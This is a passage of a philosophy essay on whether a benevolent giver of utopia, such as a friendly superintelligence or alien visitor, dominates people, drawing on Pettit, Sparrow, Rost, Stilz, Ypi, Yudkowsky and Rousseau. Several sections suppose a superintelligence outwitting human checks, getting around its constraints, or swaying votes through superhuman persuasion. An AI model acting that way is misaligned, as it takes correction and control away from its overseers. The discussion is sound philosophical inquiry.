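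He uses the eyeball test to measure how much protection people need. They have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. The test concerns reasons rather than feelings, so a timid man who blushes in front of his grocer may be free, while a courtier who feels at ease with a king who could behead him is not.

States tax and imprison people, so Pettit also needs to explain how citizens can be free under a government. In 1997 he argued that they must be able to contest its decisions effectively, through public discussion open to every interest and opinion in the society. He later added that they must share equally in influencing the government and be ready to resist it if it stops responding. If the visitor on the hill held a public meeting every month and took careful notes, it would still fail this requirement,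 because nothing would happen to it if it ignored what people said.

### Sparrow's argument about friendly machines

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Some researchers fear that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could destroy humanity, and they try to work out how to make it care about people. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even a superintelligence that cared about people would dominate them on Pettit's definition, because it could interfere in any of their choices and they could do nothing about it. They would live as they pleased only while it let them. Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk of creating such a machine, people have a strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it.

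One of the three objections Sparrow considers is that a friendly machine would interfere with people only to serve their interests. He replies that a dictator who does the same is still a dictator, and that power used in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

Another objection is that the machine could first ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, like a civil service. Sparrow partly accepts this, since people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he thinks a government has to be "hostage to reason". It must justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and it must give way if they aren't convinced, because in the end they can overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any human attempt to limit its power, so it would consult people only by choice and could stop at any time.

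Finally, designers might guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He argues that a machine that merely never will want to harm people still dominates them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. A machine that cannot want to harm them would leave them free, but he doubts that anyone could build one, and he is unsure whether something with such fixed desires would be an agent. Making its motives permanent would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests differed from their own.

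The replies to the first two objections follow from Pettit's definition, so anyone who accepts the definition should accept them. The third reply is less secure. Pettit allows that a phobia can remove a power to interfere, but it is hard to say why a designed aversion to cruelty that the machine could never overcome would remove that power if we call it a phobia but not if we call it good character. Sparrow also asks for too little. A machine that could not want to harm anyone might still close every bar for the sake of public health. Pettit regards paternalism as a clear example of domination, so to avoid dominating people, the machine would have to be unable to overrule them even for their own good.

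### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates Sparrow's argument in numbered steps:

1. People ought to want freedom.
2. If they ought to want freedom, they ought not to want anything that dominates them.
3. If they ought not to want anything that dominates them, they ought not to wish for a friendly super-AI.
4. So they ought not to wish for a friendly super-AI.

The third premise depends on two others. The first is that not wanting domination means not wanting anything to have the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in our choices. The second is that a friendly super-AI would have that capacity.

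Luck then replaces the AI with God, using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of an omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free being whose goodness follows from the other attributes. Each of Sparrow's answers seems to apply equally well to God. Like the AI, God would act benevolently. God might consult people, but they could not remove God from power and could hardly look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore prefer that God not exist, even if God never intervened in the world.

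This conclusion is awkward for people who want God to exist, whether or not they believe in him, and Luck is writing for them. Someone who is glad that there is no all-powerful ruler in heaven can accept it without embarrassment. The parallel therefore persuades only people who want God to exist, though there are many of them.

Luck finds no relevant difference between the two cases and suggests rejecting the first premise instead. He compares two futures in which new technology slowly corrupts humanity, which decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one future, the AI can never act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI prevents the war. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though its AI dominates people. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally" free, as free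 as possible while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when it was right to do so.

He supports this with Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive the children of adequate care and intimacy. He also imagines an alien civilisation that could overpower humanity but is too good to do so without an excellent reason, and he finds it suspect to wish that it didn't exist. He thinks the loss of freedom might not be bad if a friendly super-AI were the right kind of agent, but he isn't confident that it would be.

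Luck's two futures show that other things can matter more than freedom. Sparrow could agree, since he allows that people might sometimes have reason to consent to become an AI's pets. But the case is persuasive largely because of the aliens. Pettit's basic liberties are choices that everyone can enjoy together, so they would not include exterminating one's neighbours. To test whether the AI's power is itself objectionable, suppose people vote for a clumsy constitution that will harm nobody else and only mildly inconvenience them, and the AI rewrites it overnight. Many readers who were glad about the rescue would object to this. It also matters whether the rescue needed a master, since a court controlled jointly by humans and aliens, and strong enough to stop the war, would have brought the same benefit without giving anyone unchecked power.

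The comparison with parents supports Luck's argument less than it seems to. Parents' power over children is supposed to shrink as the children grow up. Luck himself says that children's limited abilities may justify a kind of domination that would be wrong for adults.

### Whether anyone could be free in Pettit's sense

Simpson criticizes the idea of freedom that Sparrow relies on. He imagines three masters, none of whom can interfere with a slave alone, though any two can together. If one wants to interfere and the other two refuse, each of those two dominates the slave, because either could make the interference possible by changing his mind. If all three are benevolent, the slave still depends on their goodwill and still has reason to keep them happy, so Simpson thinks they dominate him jointly.

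Simpson's real-life version is a young Dalit, a member of the lowest group in India's caste system, who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not two. In the past, villagers lynched Dalits for this. Suppose every villager has since come to reject caste completely, and he draws his water without thinking about danger. Only their convictions restrain the villagers, and Pettit does not count convictions as a check. Simpson argues that, by Pettit's standard, they still dominate the young man.

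The same is true of everyone who lives near other people, since some group could always combine against any individual. Pettit can't simply deny that a loose collection of people has such a power, because he thinks citizens' power to resist the state together is what keeps it from dominating them. Either the people can act together, in which case they dominate each individual, or they can't, and the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's virtue.

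In a reply he first made with Frank Lovett in 2019 and repeats in 2026, Pettit distinguishes between its being possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you and its being possible only *that* an agent with this power will come to exist. Only the first is domination, while the second is a risk to worry about as far as it is likely. For example, hostile racists in a café already dominate a man who walks in if each of them knows that the others would back him up, but not if none of them knows that the others are hostile too.

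This is a good answer to the case of the reformed village, though it has the odd consequence that a man's freedom in the café depends on what strangers know about one another. It doesn't clear the kindly master or the visitor on the hill of domination, because they already have the power and know it. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) uses the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's account, which draws a similar distinction in a different way. On her account, others' ability to interfere is domination only if it rests on a robust, structural inequality of power. The reformed villagers would then not dominate the Dalit, but the visitor would dominate everybody.

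Simpson's conclusion gives weaker support than it may seem to the view that people could be free under the visitor. A person can consistently accept that people are free while relying on their neighbours' virtue and deny that they would be free while relying on the visitor's. A villager who turned violent would need others to join him, and the rest could defend the victim, whereas the visitor needs nobody's help and nobody could defend anyone against it.

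### Probability and rank

Other critics think that only the likelihood of interference matters. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, criticise a position midway between the liberal and republican ones. According to the abstract, liberals hold that more or less probable constraints make people unfree, and counting the mere possibility of a constraint would mean that unfreedom is everywhere. Simpson reports Matthew Kramer's related example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone but lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free.

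The two views disagree about the visitor. Suppose the chance that it will interfere with a certain woman is one in a million, while her elected government is certain to tax her. If only probability matters, the tax office takes away more of her freedom than the visitor, which takes away almost none. On Pettit's view, the visitor makes her unfree and the tax does not, provided that citizens control the government on equal terms. His critics find this hard to believe, especially as he once said that even imprisonment need not take away a person's freedom. Pettit answers that interference is more concerning the more likely it is, but that being in someone's power is a separate concern, which stays the same however unlikely interference is.

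When the risk is negligible, one can ask what the second concern amounts to. A slave who knows for certain that his master will never interfere has no reason to flatter him and can plan his life with confidence. If something is still wrong, it may be that one man is the other's master.

Niko Kolodny develops this idea in *The Pecking Order* (2023). Kolodny (2024) says that the republican tradition was one of his inspirations, but he bases his objection on inferiority. According to Wilson's (2024) review, he argues that people have claims against inferiority, meaning claims not to stand below others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. Such inequalities are less objectionable, or unobjectionable, when they are brief, limited or easy to escape, or when the people involved are equals in some other relationship. He also thinks that nobody can satisfy a complaint about others' mere capacity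 to interfere, since others always have it.

Inferiority, unlike domination, requires the parties to acknowledge the inequality. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that they do so when the stronger party uses its power or endorses having it, or when the weaker submits. A master could therefore end his slave's inferiority by sincerely refusing to act as a master, but he would still dominate the slave until he gave up the power. Pettit regards inferiority and domination as separate complaints, both present in slavery, and denies that the first explains the second.

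Kolodny also holds that only individual, natural persons can stand in these relations, so an artificial superintelligence could not make anyone its inferior. Yet people who dislike the idea of becoming an AI's pets seem to object to their rank at least as much as to any danger. One of Kolodny's reasons for the restriction is that ranking an individual below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. That reason hardly applies to a single machine that talks to people and makes its own decisions. A person who feels demoted by such a machine could reasonably reject the restriction and keep the rest of Kolodny's view.

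### Authority that people cannot check

A republican's usual remedy for unchecked power is to add checks. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this remedy has always depended on rulers and ruled having minds of roughly the same kind. He assesses institutions on six conditions:

- legitimacy, or a defensible right to govern;
- accountability;
- corrigibility, which means that people can correct the institution or shut it down;
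- non-domination;
- subsidiarity, which means that it handles only what lower bodies cannot;
- resilience, which means that its failure would not bring down everything else.

Rost first applies the conditions to existing bodies. Central bankers know more about money than legislators do, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. If the bank is secretive, the other two checks still work. Member states, the European Parliament and the courts similarly restrain the European Commission, although some critics think too little real political contest remains.

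Rost then imagines a superintelligent authority with extensive safeguards. It has a narrow mandate that people must renew periodically, human institutions may suspend or dissolve it, and it sincerely tries to do its job. He still finds structural failures on four of the six conditions. Better design might solve two of them, for instance if several systems checked one another so that no single failure was fatal. He argues that the other two, the failures of legitimacy and non-domination, need new theory. People can't contest a decision they can't judge, and a formal power to override decisions means little if people can't use it in practice. Accountability has the same weakness, so checks that used to make up for one another's faults would degrade together.

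Rost expects the objection that his framework is rigged because it applies democratic standards to something no human can match. He replies that it gives varied results for existing institutions. That shows some institutions can pass, but it doesn't show that any superintelligent authority could have passed the test of non-domination. He defines the system as far more capable than its overseers, and he treats the uncontrolled power to interfere as inherent in that gap.

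Greater intelligence might not be enough by itself to give a superintelligence the power to dominate people, since a prisoner can be much cleverer than his guards and still be locked up. But Pettit counts misrepresenting a person's options as a form of interference, and a superintelligence could do that as long as it had someone to talk to.

### Changing what the giver can do

The visitor on the hill is the easiest case for a republican to condemn. Whether a republican would condemn the other cases depends on details that the phrase "a benevolent giver" leaves out.

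| The giver | Pettit's account | If only the probability of interference matters | Kolodny's account, if the giver is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and could interfere | It dominates people, however kind it is | Almost no loss of freedom if it is very unlikely to interfere | People are its inferiors if it uses or endorses its power, or if they submit |
| Stays but cannot interfere | No domination, if something firmer than goodwill prevents it | No loss | People may still rank below it in regard |
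| Serves under human command | Depends on who commands it and why it obeys | Depends on what its commanders are likely to do | Its commanders may rank above everyone else |
| Leaves for ever | No domination by the giver | No loss from the giver | No relationship, so no inferiority |

If the visitor stays and destroys its weapons but could build new ones in an afternoon, little has changed. If it still supplies the medicine or the seed corn, it can interfere by threatening to stop. So for the visitor to be unable to interfere, it must have no way to regain its power, and people must be able to live without its supplies. If human guards keep it powerless, the guards need a check too. Even then, people may bow to the visitor in the street, perhaps out of gratitude or in the hope of another gift. Pettit doesn't treat a wish for someone's patronage as evidence of domination, so Kolodny's complaint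 about unequal regard fits this case better.

Suppose the visitor acts only on human orders. If one general gives the orders, he replaces the visitor as the citizens' master, and is probably a worse one. If parliament gives them, the citizens' freedom depends on whether they control parliament. Simpson is sceptical here too, because one vote among fifty million gives each citizen little control, and it is unclear how it helps that everyone else has equally little.

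It also matters why the visitor obeys. Rost gives several reasons a superintelligent system might accept correction. It might sincerely value being corrected, or reason its way to that view. It might be unable to get around its constraints, though nobody has shown how to arrange this. Or it might not be clever enough to do so, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. If the visitor obeys because it values obedience, Pettit would have to say that it still dominates people, as a kindly master would still dominate a slave whose orders he had resolved to follow. Only a visitor that could not disobey would be an instrument in the full sense.

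A giver that leaves for ever is the hardest for a republican to object to. If it watches from orbit and could soon return, it can still interfere, and so it still dominates people. If it has died or gone somewhere from which it can't return, no agent with that power remains. Another such visitor might come one day, but that was equally true before the gift.

The visitor must also leave no master behind. If it appoints a king before it leaves, the king dominates the citizens. It might instead leave a machine that arrests anyone who brews beer. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal as circumstances change, guided by its representations of them, even if it only carries out a fixed set of plans. The machine fits that description and the citizens can't control it, so it plausibly dominates them, although it never chooses whom to arrest. An unamendable constitution is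 not an agent, so a republican would have to direct a complaint of domination at the judges and police who enforce it. Other people can persuade, outvote or replace them, unless the visitor has made that impossible.

A republican can also object that the visitor had overwhelming power on the day of the gift and used it to replace one set of options with another. Pettit says that someone who learns afterwards that she was once in another's power should recognise that she was not fully free at the time. But only the people alive that day can make this complaint on their own behalf, since their great-great-grandchildren have never been in the visitor's power.

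In one case, a migrating people comes to an empty valley and finds a city with working hospitals, full libraries and a sensible constitution carved on the wall of the council house. The builders died out long ago and never knew that anyone would come. The newcomers decide to stay, though they are free to leave or to change the constitution. No builder ever had power over them, and inferiority in Kolodny's sense requires a relationship, which they never had with the builders. If some of them still feel that the city would be worth more if they had built it, domination cannot be the reason. They may mind having had no influence over its shape, which is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, or they may think that building it would have been worthwhile in itself. A republican would ask only whether the new council answers to the people who live there.

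## Gifts that were asked for and gifts that were imposed

The newcomers in the valley could have walked past the empty city, but other gifts are imposed on people who were content with what they had and who may object that nobody asked them. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin (1999) imagined a rich man who wants to give money to the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortable but would benefit somewhat from more. Old hostility between the two governments prevents him from landing there or talking to anyone, so he drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth five million dollars, from his plane, taking care not to hit anybody. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks a man's arm. Shiffrin thought the injured man had a genuine complaint, even if the gold left him better off overall.

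Shiffrin's explanation depends on what kind of good the injury brings. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm while dragging him out of danger, because this spares him a worse harm. But nobody may break his arm without his consent to give him a pure benefit, which is a good that neither removes nor prevents a harm. Her examples of pure benefits include an exceptional memory and twenty extra IQ points.

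A utopia given to humanity would both rescue people from harm and provide benefits beyond that. Suppose the visitor's gift makes everyone ill for a week. Under Shiffrin's distinction, the visitor can be excused if the illness immunises people who would otherwise have died of the liver parasite, at least if the visitor had no way of asking them first. The same excuse isn't available if the illness gives healthy people perfect pitch. Ending disease, hunger and war is mostly rescue, so a desperate people would have less to complain of than a comfortable one that received the same gift without asking for it.

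The case doesn't show that a gift which hurts nobody wrongs anybody. If every cube had landed on soft grass, the islanders could complain about the risk but perhaps little else. Their complaint also has little to do with who made them rich. It would be just as strong against a neighbour who had dropped the gold from a roof. But Shiffrin understood harm broadly, as a condition that puts a person's life or circumstances sharply in conflict with her will. A woman who loved her country's quarrelsome old parliament and wakes up under the visitor's excellent new one might be harmed in that sense without being physically injured.

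### Good government by outsiders

Colonial powers killed, enslaved and robbed the people they ruled. Philosophers who write about colonialism agree on this, but some also ask whether a colonial government that did none of these things would still wrong its subjects. Such a government would resemble the giver of a utopia, who does none of them either.

The political theorist Lea Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, argues that even benign colonialism is wrong. She thinks that peoples who form a political association must make its rules, and live under them, on equal and reciprocal terms. Colonisers violate this requirement by imposing the rules. She compares benign colonialism to the case of a woman whose parents forced her to marry a tyrannical drunk, regretted it, and then made her leave him and marry a richer and more sophisticated man. The woman had no more say in the second marriage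 than in the first. Ypi allows that an improvement might outweigh the wrong of imposing it, but she doesn't think it removes that wrong.

A request would remove much of this wrong, because Ypi requires the consent of people who are offered association. She thinks they have a duty to associate on fair terms and may act badly in refusing, but that nobody may force them. The rest of the wrong would remain. Valentini's *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* gives the example of a slave who has freely agreed to serve a kind master and is no worse off for it. Nobody imposed the arrangement, yet the master still makes all the decisions. A people that asked the visitor to rule could likewise complain that the visitor makes all the decisions, though not about how the rule began.

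In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), Stilz starts from two interests that citizens have in their institutions. As "takers" they want to be well governed, and as "makers" they want to create the institutions together. She imagines that France overthrew Qaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave every Libyan the same vote as every French citizen. She thinks France would still have wronged the Libyans, because they might have wanted a political community of their own. She developed the argument further in *The Value of Self-Determination* (2016).

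Stilz concludes that a state rightly rules a population only if it protects basic rights and if most people, in conditions of freedom, affirm their part in it rather than merely tolerate it. She quotes a remark attributed to Einstein that he regarded allegiance to a government as a business matter, like dealing with a life insurance company. Citizens who all felt this way would lose nothing if an equally just neighbour annexed their country, but she thinks most citizens care that their particular state is the product of their own cooperation.

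On this view, a request is neither necessary nor enough. A people might ask for the visitor's courts and feel nothing for them ten years later, or come to affirm courts it never asked for. Stilz counts obeying the law, paying taxes and voting as ways of making a state, as long as people do them willingly. If she is right, recipients who willingly ran the visitor's institutions for a generation would be makers in her sense.

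Valentini doubts that a just takeover involves any special wrong. She imagines Sweden taking over Canada peacefully and governing it reasonably well, with equal political rights for all, and asks whose will the Swedes have overridden. If they overrode the will of each Canadian, then Spain also wrongs the Spanish, most of whom never agreed to their government either. If they overrode the will of Canada as a collective agent, then a tyranny, also a collective agent, would have a valid complaint when someone frees its subjects. Valentini thinks that collectives matter only because they serve the legitimate interests of individuals, so a takeover that makes a society more just can't be wrong merely because the collective didn't consent.

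She sees two possibilities when a takeover leaves a society exactly as just as it was. Perhaps the takeover isn't wrong, and people object because real takeovers are violent, which has trained their intuitions to give a "false positive" in the imaginary peaceful case. Or perhaps individuals have a further interest in their collective's will, either Stilz's interest in being makers or an interest in not being disrespected. She compares the takeover to ignoring the decisions of an Oxford college's governing body, which is disrespectful because of the rules that people there accept. On either account of this interest, though, only members of a reasonably just society can complain. So, as with the gold cubes, people who were already doing well have the better case against an unrequested gift.

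The false-positive explanation has trouble with an example that Stilz uses for a different purpose. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled the department, even if he imposed the candidate she had wanted. Memories of conquest can hardly explain her reaction, since deans overrule departments without violence. Fear that he will do it again might explain it. But if the dean retired that afternoon and his successor were known never to interfere, many of her colleagues would probably still be annoyed. This case is better evidence for a maker's interest than an imaginary war would be.

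*The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism* (Agrawal and Buchanan, 2025) instead locates the wrong in the colonisers' belief that the colonised could not manage their own affairs and were in effect children. A reply, *What's (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, objects that Ypi and Stilz were asking what is wrong with colonialism as such, not what its fundamental wrong is. The belief does matter in the visitor's case. A visitor that thinks people could make a good world, but would take four centuries, insults nobody by offering to save them the time. But if it thinks they never could, its gift implies that judgment, and asking first would soften the insult only if the visitor would accept a refusal.

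### What could count as humanity's consent

Suppose the visitor agrees that it ought to ask. It still has to decide what would count as an answer from eight billion people.

Requiring unanimity would respect everyone, but it would also let any one person keep the liver drug from every patient. Even if 99.9 per cent of people said yes, eight million would have said no. Valentini describes a violent man who would consent only to laws that let him drive as fast as he liked and injure whomever he wanted. The police don't wrong him by enforcing laws he rejects. People aren't entitled to have every refusal honoured, but a rule of unanimity gives every refusal the same force.

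A majority vote avoids this, but somebody must first decide who votes. Stilz supposes that France had held a referendum on annexation across France and Libya together. France would have had about 66 million people and Libya 6 million. If all 72 million voted, with every Libyan against and 60 per cent of the French in favour, the annexation would pass with 39.6 million votes, or 55 per cent. Everyone would have had an equal vote, but the annexation would still look like a conquest. A worldwide majority could likewise accept the visitor's utopia for a country where nobody wanted it.

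Representatives could bargain over details that don't fit on a ballot paper, but they can also agree to something that the people they speak for never had in mind. Ypi recalls the Treaty of Waitangi, which Captain William Hobson concluded with Maori leaders in 1840 on behalf of Queen Victoria. In the English text, the chiefs ceded all the rights and powers of sovereignty. In the Maori text, they gave up the government over their land but kept the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship, which is close to what people now mean by sovereignty. A treaty with a visitor whose concepts differ from ours far more than Hobson's did from the chiefs' would be even easier to misunderstand.

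Opinion polls give a rough idea of what people would say if asked. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. It reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64 per cent includes both people who might accept a utopia from a machine that had passed its tests and people who would not accept one from any such machine. The figures cover whether and when to build the machine, but not who should judge that the conditions have been met. Public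 buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in Congress or another poll, and if only Americans were consulted, most of humanity would be left out.

The visitor could also give first and see whether people come to approve. Stilz's example is Hawaii. American planters overthrew its monarchy in 1893, the United States annexed it five years later, and when Hawaiians eventually voted on becoming a state, 93 per cent were in favour. She infers that there is no longer any reason to restore independence. But the ballot did not include independence as an option, and many voters came from families who had arrived after the overthrow. Even a fair vote would show only that the wrong had ended. A woman who has grown to love the husband her parents chose can be glad to stay with him and still resent them for arranging the marriage. And approval counts for little if the gift itself manufactures it, as Walzer's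 Swedish chemical would.

### What people would want if they knew more

Under hypothetical consent, the visitor holds no vote and gives people what they would have asked for if they had understood the matter well enough. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed this as the aim of a superintelligent AI. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B because he wants the diamond. The AI would work out humanity's volition in this sense, meaning our wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to do it.

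One of his stated aims was to keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny, and the proposal serves this aim better than it may seem to. If people would wish, on reflection, to build their own future, an AI that followed their extrapolated wishes would leave them to build it, and might intervene only to stop them from destroying themselves first. Someone who values self-authorship could accept such an AI without giving up her view if she is confident that most people would share it after reflection.

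The standard objection to hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, and he learns its value on Tuesday, nobody can force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Yudkowsky's version avoids part of this objection because it relies on what a better-informed person would choose, while the buyer in Dworkin's example relies on what an ignorant one would have chosen. This makes it good evidence of what would serve people. But when the AI opens box B, it has only found out what Fred would choose, and he still hasn't made a choice.

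The difference hardly matters for Fred, who would say "of course, the other box" as soon as anyone told him. Yudkowsky saw that other extrapolated wishes might be far from anything the person could recognise. A devout grandmother might want a world without her church if she knew more and thought faster. As she is now, she might not even be able to follow the explanation. If the AI gave her that world, it would be treating the agreement of somebody she might have become as her own.

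### People who refuse and people not yet born

How much a refusal matters depends partly on whether the giver can divide the gift. A man who doesn't want the liver pill can refuse it without depriving anyone else, but he can't refuse a new constitution or a new climate while his neighbours accept it. For gifts that everyone must share, the visitor could set aside places where the old arrangements continue, if the people who want to keep them live close enough together. Stilz treats actual minorities similarly. On her view, a group that has its own territory and representative practices but can't affirm its state has some claim to a new political arrangement, even if the state has treated it well. Scattered anarchists have no such claim, because they could not run a separate territory and everyone has a duty to support some minimally just state. But an anarchist's neighbours help maintain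 the state he dislikes, and any of them may come to agree with him. If a visitor imposed the state, the anarchist can fairly ask why his duty to support some just state should oblige him to accept this one.

Nobody can ask later generations for their consent. Shiffrin's paper examines the most extreme form of this problem, lawsuits in which children, usually disabled ones, claim damages for burdens that come with having been born. Parents impose a life on a child who can't agree to it, and the life brings serious harms as well as benefits. Jefferson's complaint about the dead binding the living applies to the builders of a utopia as much as to the visitor, so the missing consent of the unborn can't be what makes the given utopia worse. Ypi compares citizens who never agreed to their state with children in a family, whose lack of consent troubles us less because they will one day run the household.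 By that standard, the visitor's courts would be acceptable to people born under them if those people could expect to take charge of the courts.

### A lawgiver who needs the people's vote

Rousseau described a benevolent outsider who asks for consent. In the chapter on the Lawgiver in *The Social Contract*, he says that discovering the best rules for a society would take a superior intelligence that saw all human passions without feeling any of them, and whose happiness did not depend on ours but who was willing to care about ours. It would take gods, he says, to give laws to human beings. Yet his Lawgiver only drafts the laws and may not rule, and Rousseau praises Lycurgus for giving up the throne before he gave Sparta its constitution. The laws bind no one until the people have freely voted for them. Rousseau notes that Greek cities often had foreigners write their laws. As he tells it,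 the ten men who drafted Rome's early code told the Romans that nothing would become law without their consent, and urged them to "be yourselves the authors of the laws which are to make you happy".

For Rousseau, then, a people can receive its whole constitution from a stranger and remain free. The great difficulty, he thought, is that a people can't appreciate good laws without the public spirit that those laws are meant to produce. The Lawgiver can't reason with a people that lacks this spirit, and may not force it to accept the laws. According to Rousseau, the founders of nations therefore claimed that their laws came from the gods, which let them persuade without convincing. The people then vote without being threatened, but they approve the laws because they believe a story about where the laws came from.

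A visitor far more capable than any human would hardly need a story to win support for its gift. Suppose 30 per cent of people want its utopia, it gives a speech, and the next day 80 per cent want it. Perhaps it gave them good reasons, or perhaps it is just very good at making speeches. One way to find out is to have dull human speakers present the same arguments to people who missed the speech, alongside the best case against the gift. If support settles at 75 per cent, the arguments caused most of the increase, and if it settles at 35, the visitor's skill as a speaker did. The method fails where only the visitor can work out what the gift would lead to, because then nobody else can write the case against it.

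The visitor could also win the vote without arguing for its constitution, by making people dependent on its gifts. Ypi points out that many treaties between European settlers and indigenous peoples followed trade that had made the indigenous side dependent on goods the settlers had introduced, such as alcohol and guns. She thinks offers of association should be made in good faith, and that a manipulated agreement does not remedy the wrong. If the visitor handed out a year's supply of liver pills and held the vote on its constitution in the eleventh month, people would vote knowing that their pills were about to run out.

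### Whether asking makes people the authors

Now suppose that none of these difficulties arises. Every adult understands the offer and nobody has manipulated anyone. They vote, and each of them signs a single sentence asking for a good world. The visitor supplies one and leaves. No one can accuse the visitor of wronging anybody, but whether the new world is the people's own work is a separate question.

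The signatories are authors in one old sense of the word. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), called a person the author of whatever someone else does on his authority, so a man who authorises an agent to sign a contract is the author of the signature. The ten Roman lawmakers used the word in much the same way. The Romans could make themselves authors by voting because they supplied the authority. Collective self-authorship also takes choices and work, and the signatories made one choice and did almost no work. Like the editor who publishes a novel without cutting a chapter, they are responsible for the result but did not write it.

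Comparing a requested utopia with an accidental one helps to show what the request adds. In one world, the people asked for their utopia. In another, a ship carrying self-assembling hospitals and libraries to a different planet crashed in a desert, and they assembled themselves before anyone could stop them. Nobody imposed this second utopia, so its recipients have no giver to blame. Suppose a reader prefers requested gifts to imposed ones. If she thinks these two worlds are equally good, she cared about the request because it meant the giver had done nothing wrong. If she still prefers the first, she may value the one decision its people made about their future. Her preference may also rest on an assumption that the first world will work better, since people do seem to cooperate more under a rule they have voted for than under the same rule imposed on them.

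I expect most readers' preference to shrink a good deal in this test but not quite vanish. Raz thought people author their lives through successive decisions, so he could give some credit for a single very large one. Kant would give hardly any, since he wanted humanity to owe its perfection to its own reason, and wishing for a better world takes very little reasoning.

People would contribute more if their request were longer. If they spent thirty years arguing about what to ask for, and gave the visitor four thousand pages on how their schools should teach and when their courts should show mercy, they would have done much of the thinking that goes into a constitution before the visitor began work.

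## When directing a work counts as making it

Hardly anyone would object if an architect who had never laid a brick claimed to have made a concert hall. A people that wrote four thousand pages of instructions for the visitor might make the same claim about its world. To judge that claim, we need to know how much of a work a person can hand over and still be its author. Artists have long relied on delegated execution, or work that others carry out under someone's plan or direction, so the arts offer many cases where people already agree about who made what.

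### From the architect to the recipient

Suppose the architect draws every wall, staircase and door handle of the concert hall and visits the site each week. When the builders pour a column ten centimetres out of place, she has them break it up and pour it again. Although they do nearly all the physical labour, the hall is still her work.

The painter Peter Paul Rubens ran a large workshop. In 1618 he offered pictures to the English diplomat Sir Dudley Carleton, with a list of who had painted what. Frans Snyders, a specialist in animals, had painted the eagle in Rubens's *Prometheus*. A pupil had begun another picture, and Rubens promised to retouch all of it himself so that it would pass as an original. He let others do much of the painting but could paint over anything he disliked.

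In "Paragraphs on Conceptual Art" (1967), the American artist Sol LeWitt wrote that a conceptual artist makes all the plans and decisions beforehand, so the execution is perfunctory. He wrote instructions for his wall drawings, and according to Mag Uidhir (2010), in *Minimal authorship (of sorts)*, assistants, gallery staff or even untrained volunteers often carried them out.

A patron controls much less. A banker orders an altarpiece that must show Saint Jerome in the desert, with the banker's wife kneeling in a corner. The painter decides how old the saint is, where the light falls and what the lion is doing. A woman who finds a painting at her front door and hangs it over the fireplace has no control over how it was made.

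| Person | Forms the plan | Settles the details that matter | Can correct the work | Takes responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rubens | Yes | Mostly | Yes, with his own brush | Yes, he sells it as his |
| LeWitt | Yes | Yes, in the instructions | Only if he sees the wall | Yes |
| Banker | Only the theme | Very few | He can refuse it or ask for changes | For ordering it |
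| Woman at the door | No | No | She can throw it away | For hanging it |

### Which conditions make an author

Forming a plan can't be enough, because the banker has a plan of a sort. It is hard to say which details someone has to settle, since no artist settles all of them. Mag Uidhir, a philosopher of art, has a useful answer. He argues that a person is an author of a work only as a particular kind of thing, such as a painting or a film. She is an author of it as a painting exactly when she is at least partly and directly responsible for its being a painting. She is responsible in that way if her intentions play a substantial part in giving the work at least one of the features that make something a painting.

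One of Mag Uidhir's examples is *Self-Portrait* (1995), a screenprint in eighty colours by Chuck Close. The printers' work was long and exhausting, but Close alone had chosen the image, the colour system, the scale, the medium, the surface and the number of copies. Mag Uidhir therefore thinks that the printers' intentions served only as a proxy for Close's and that Close is the sole author. On this view the amount of labour doesn't matter. Anyone who properly follows LeWitt's instructions has made a LeWitt wall drawing, but only LeWitt is its author.

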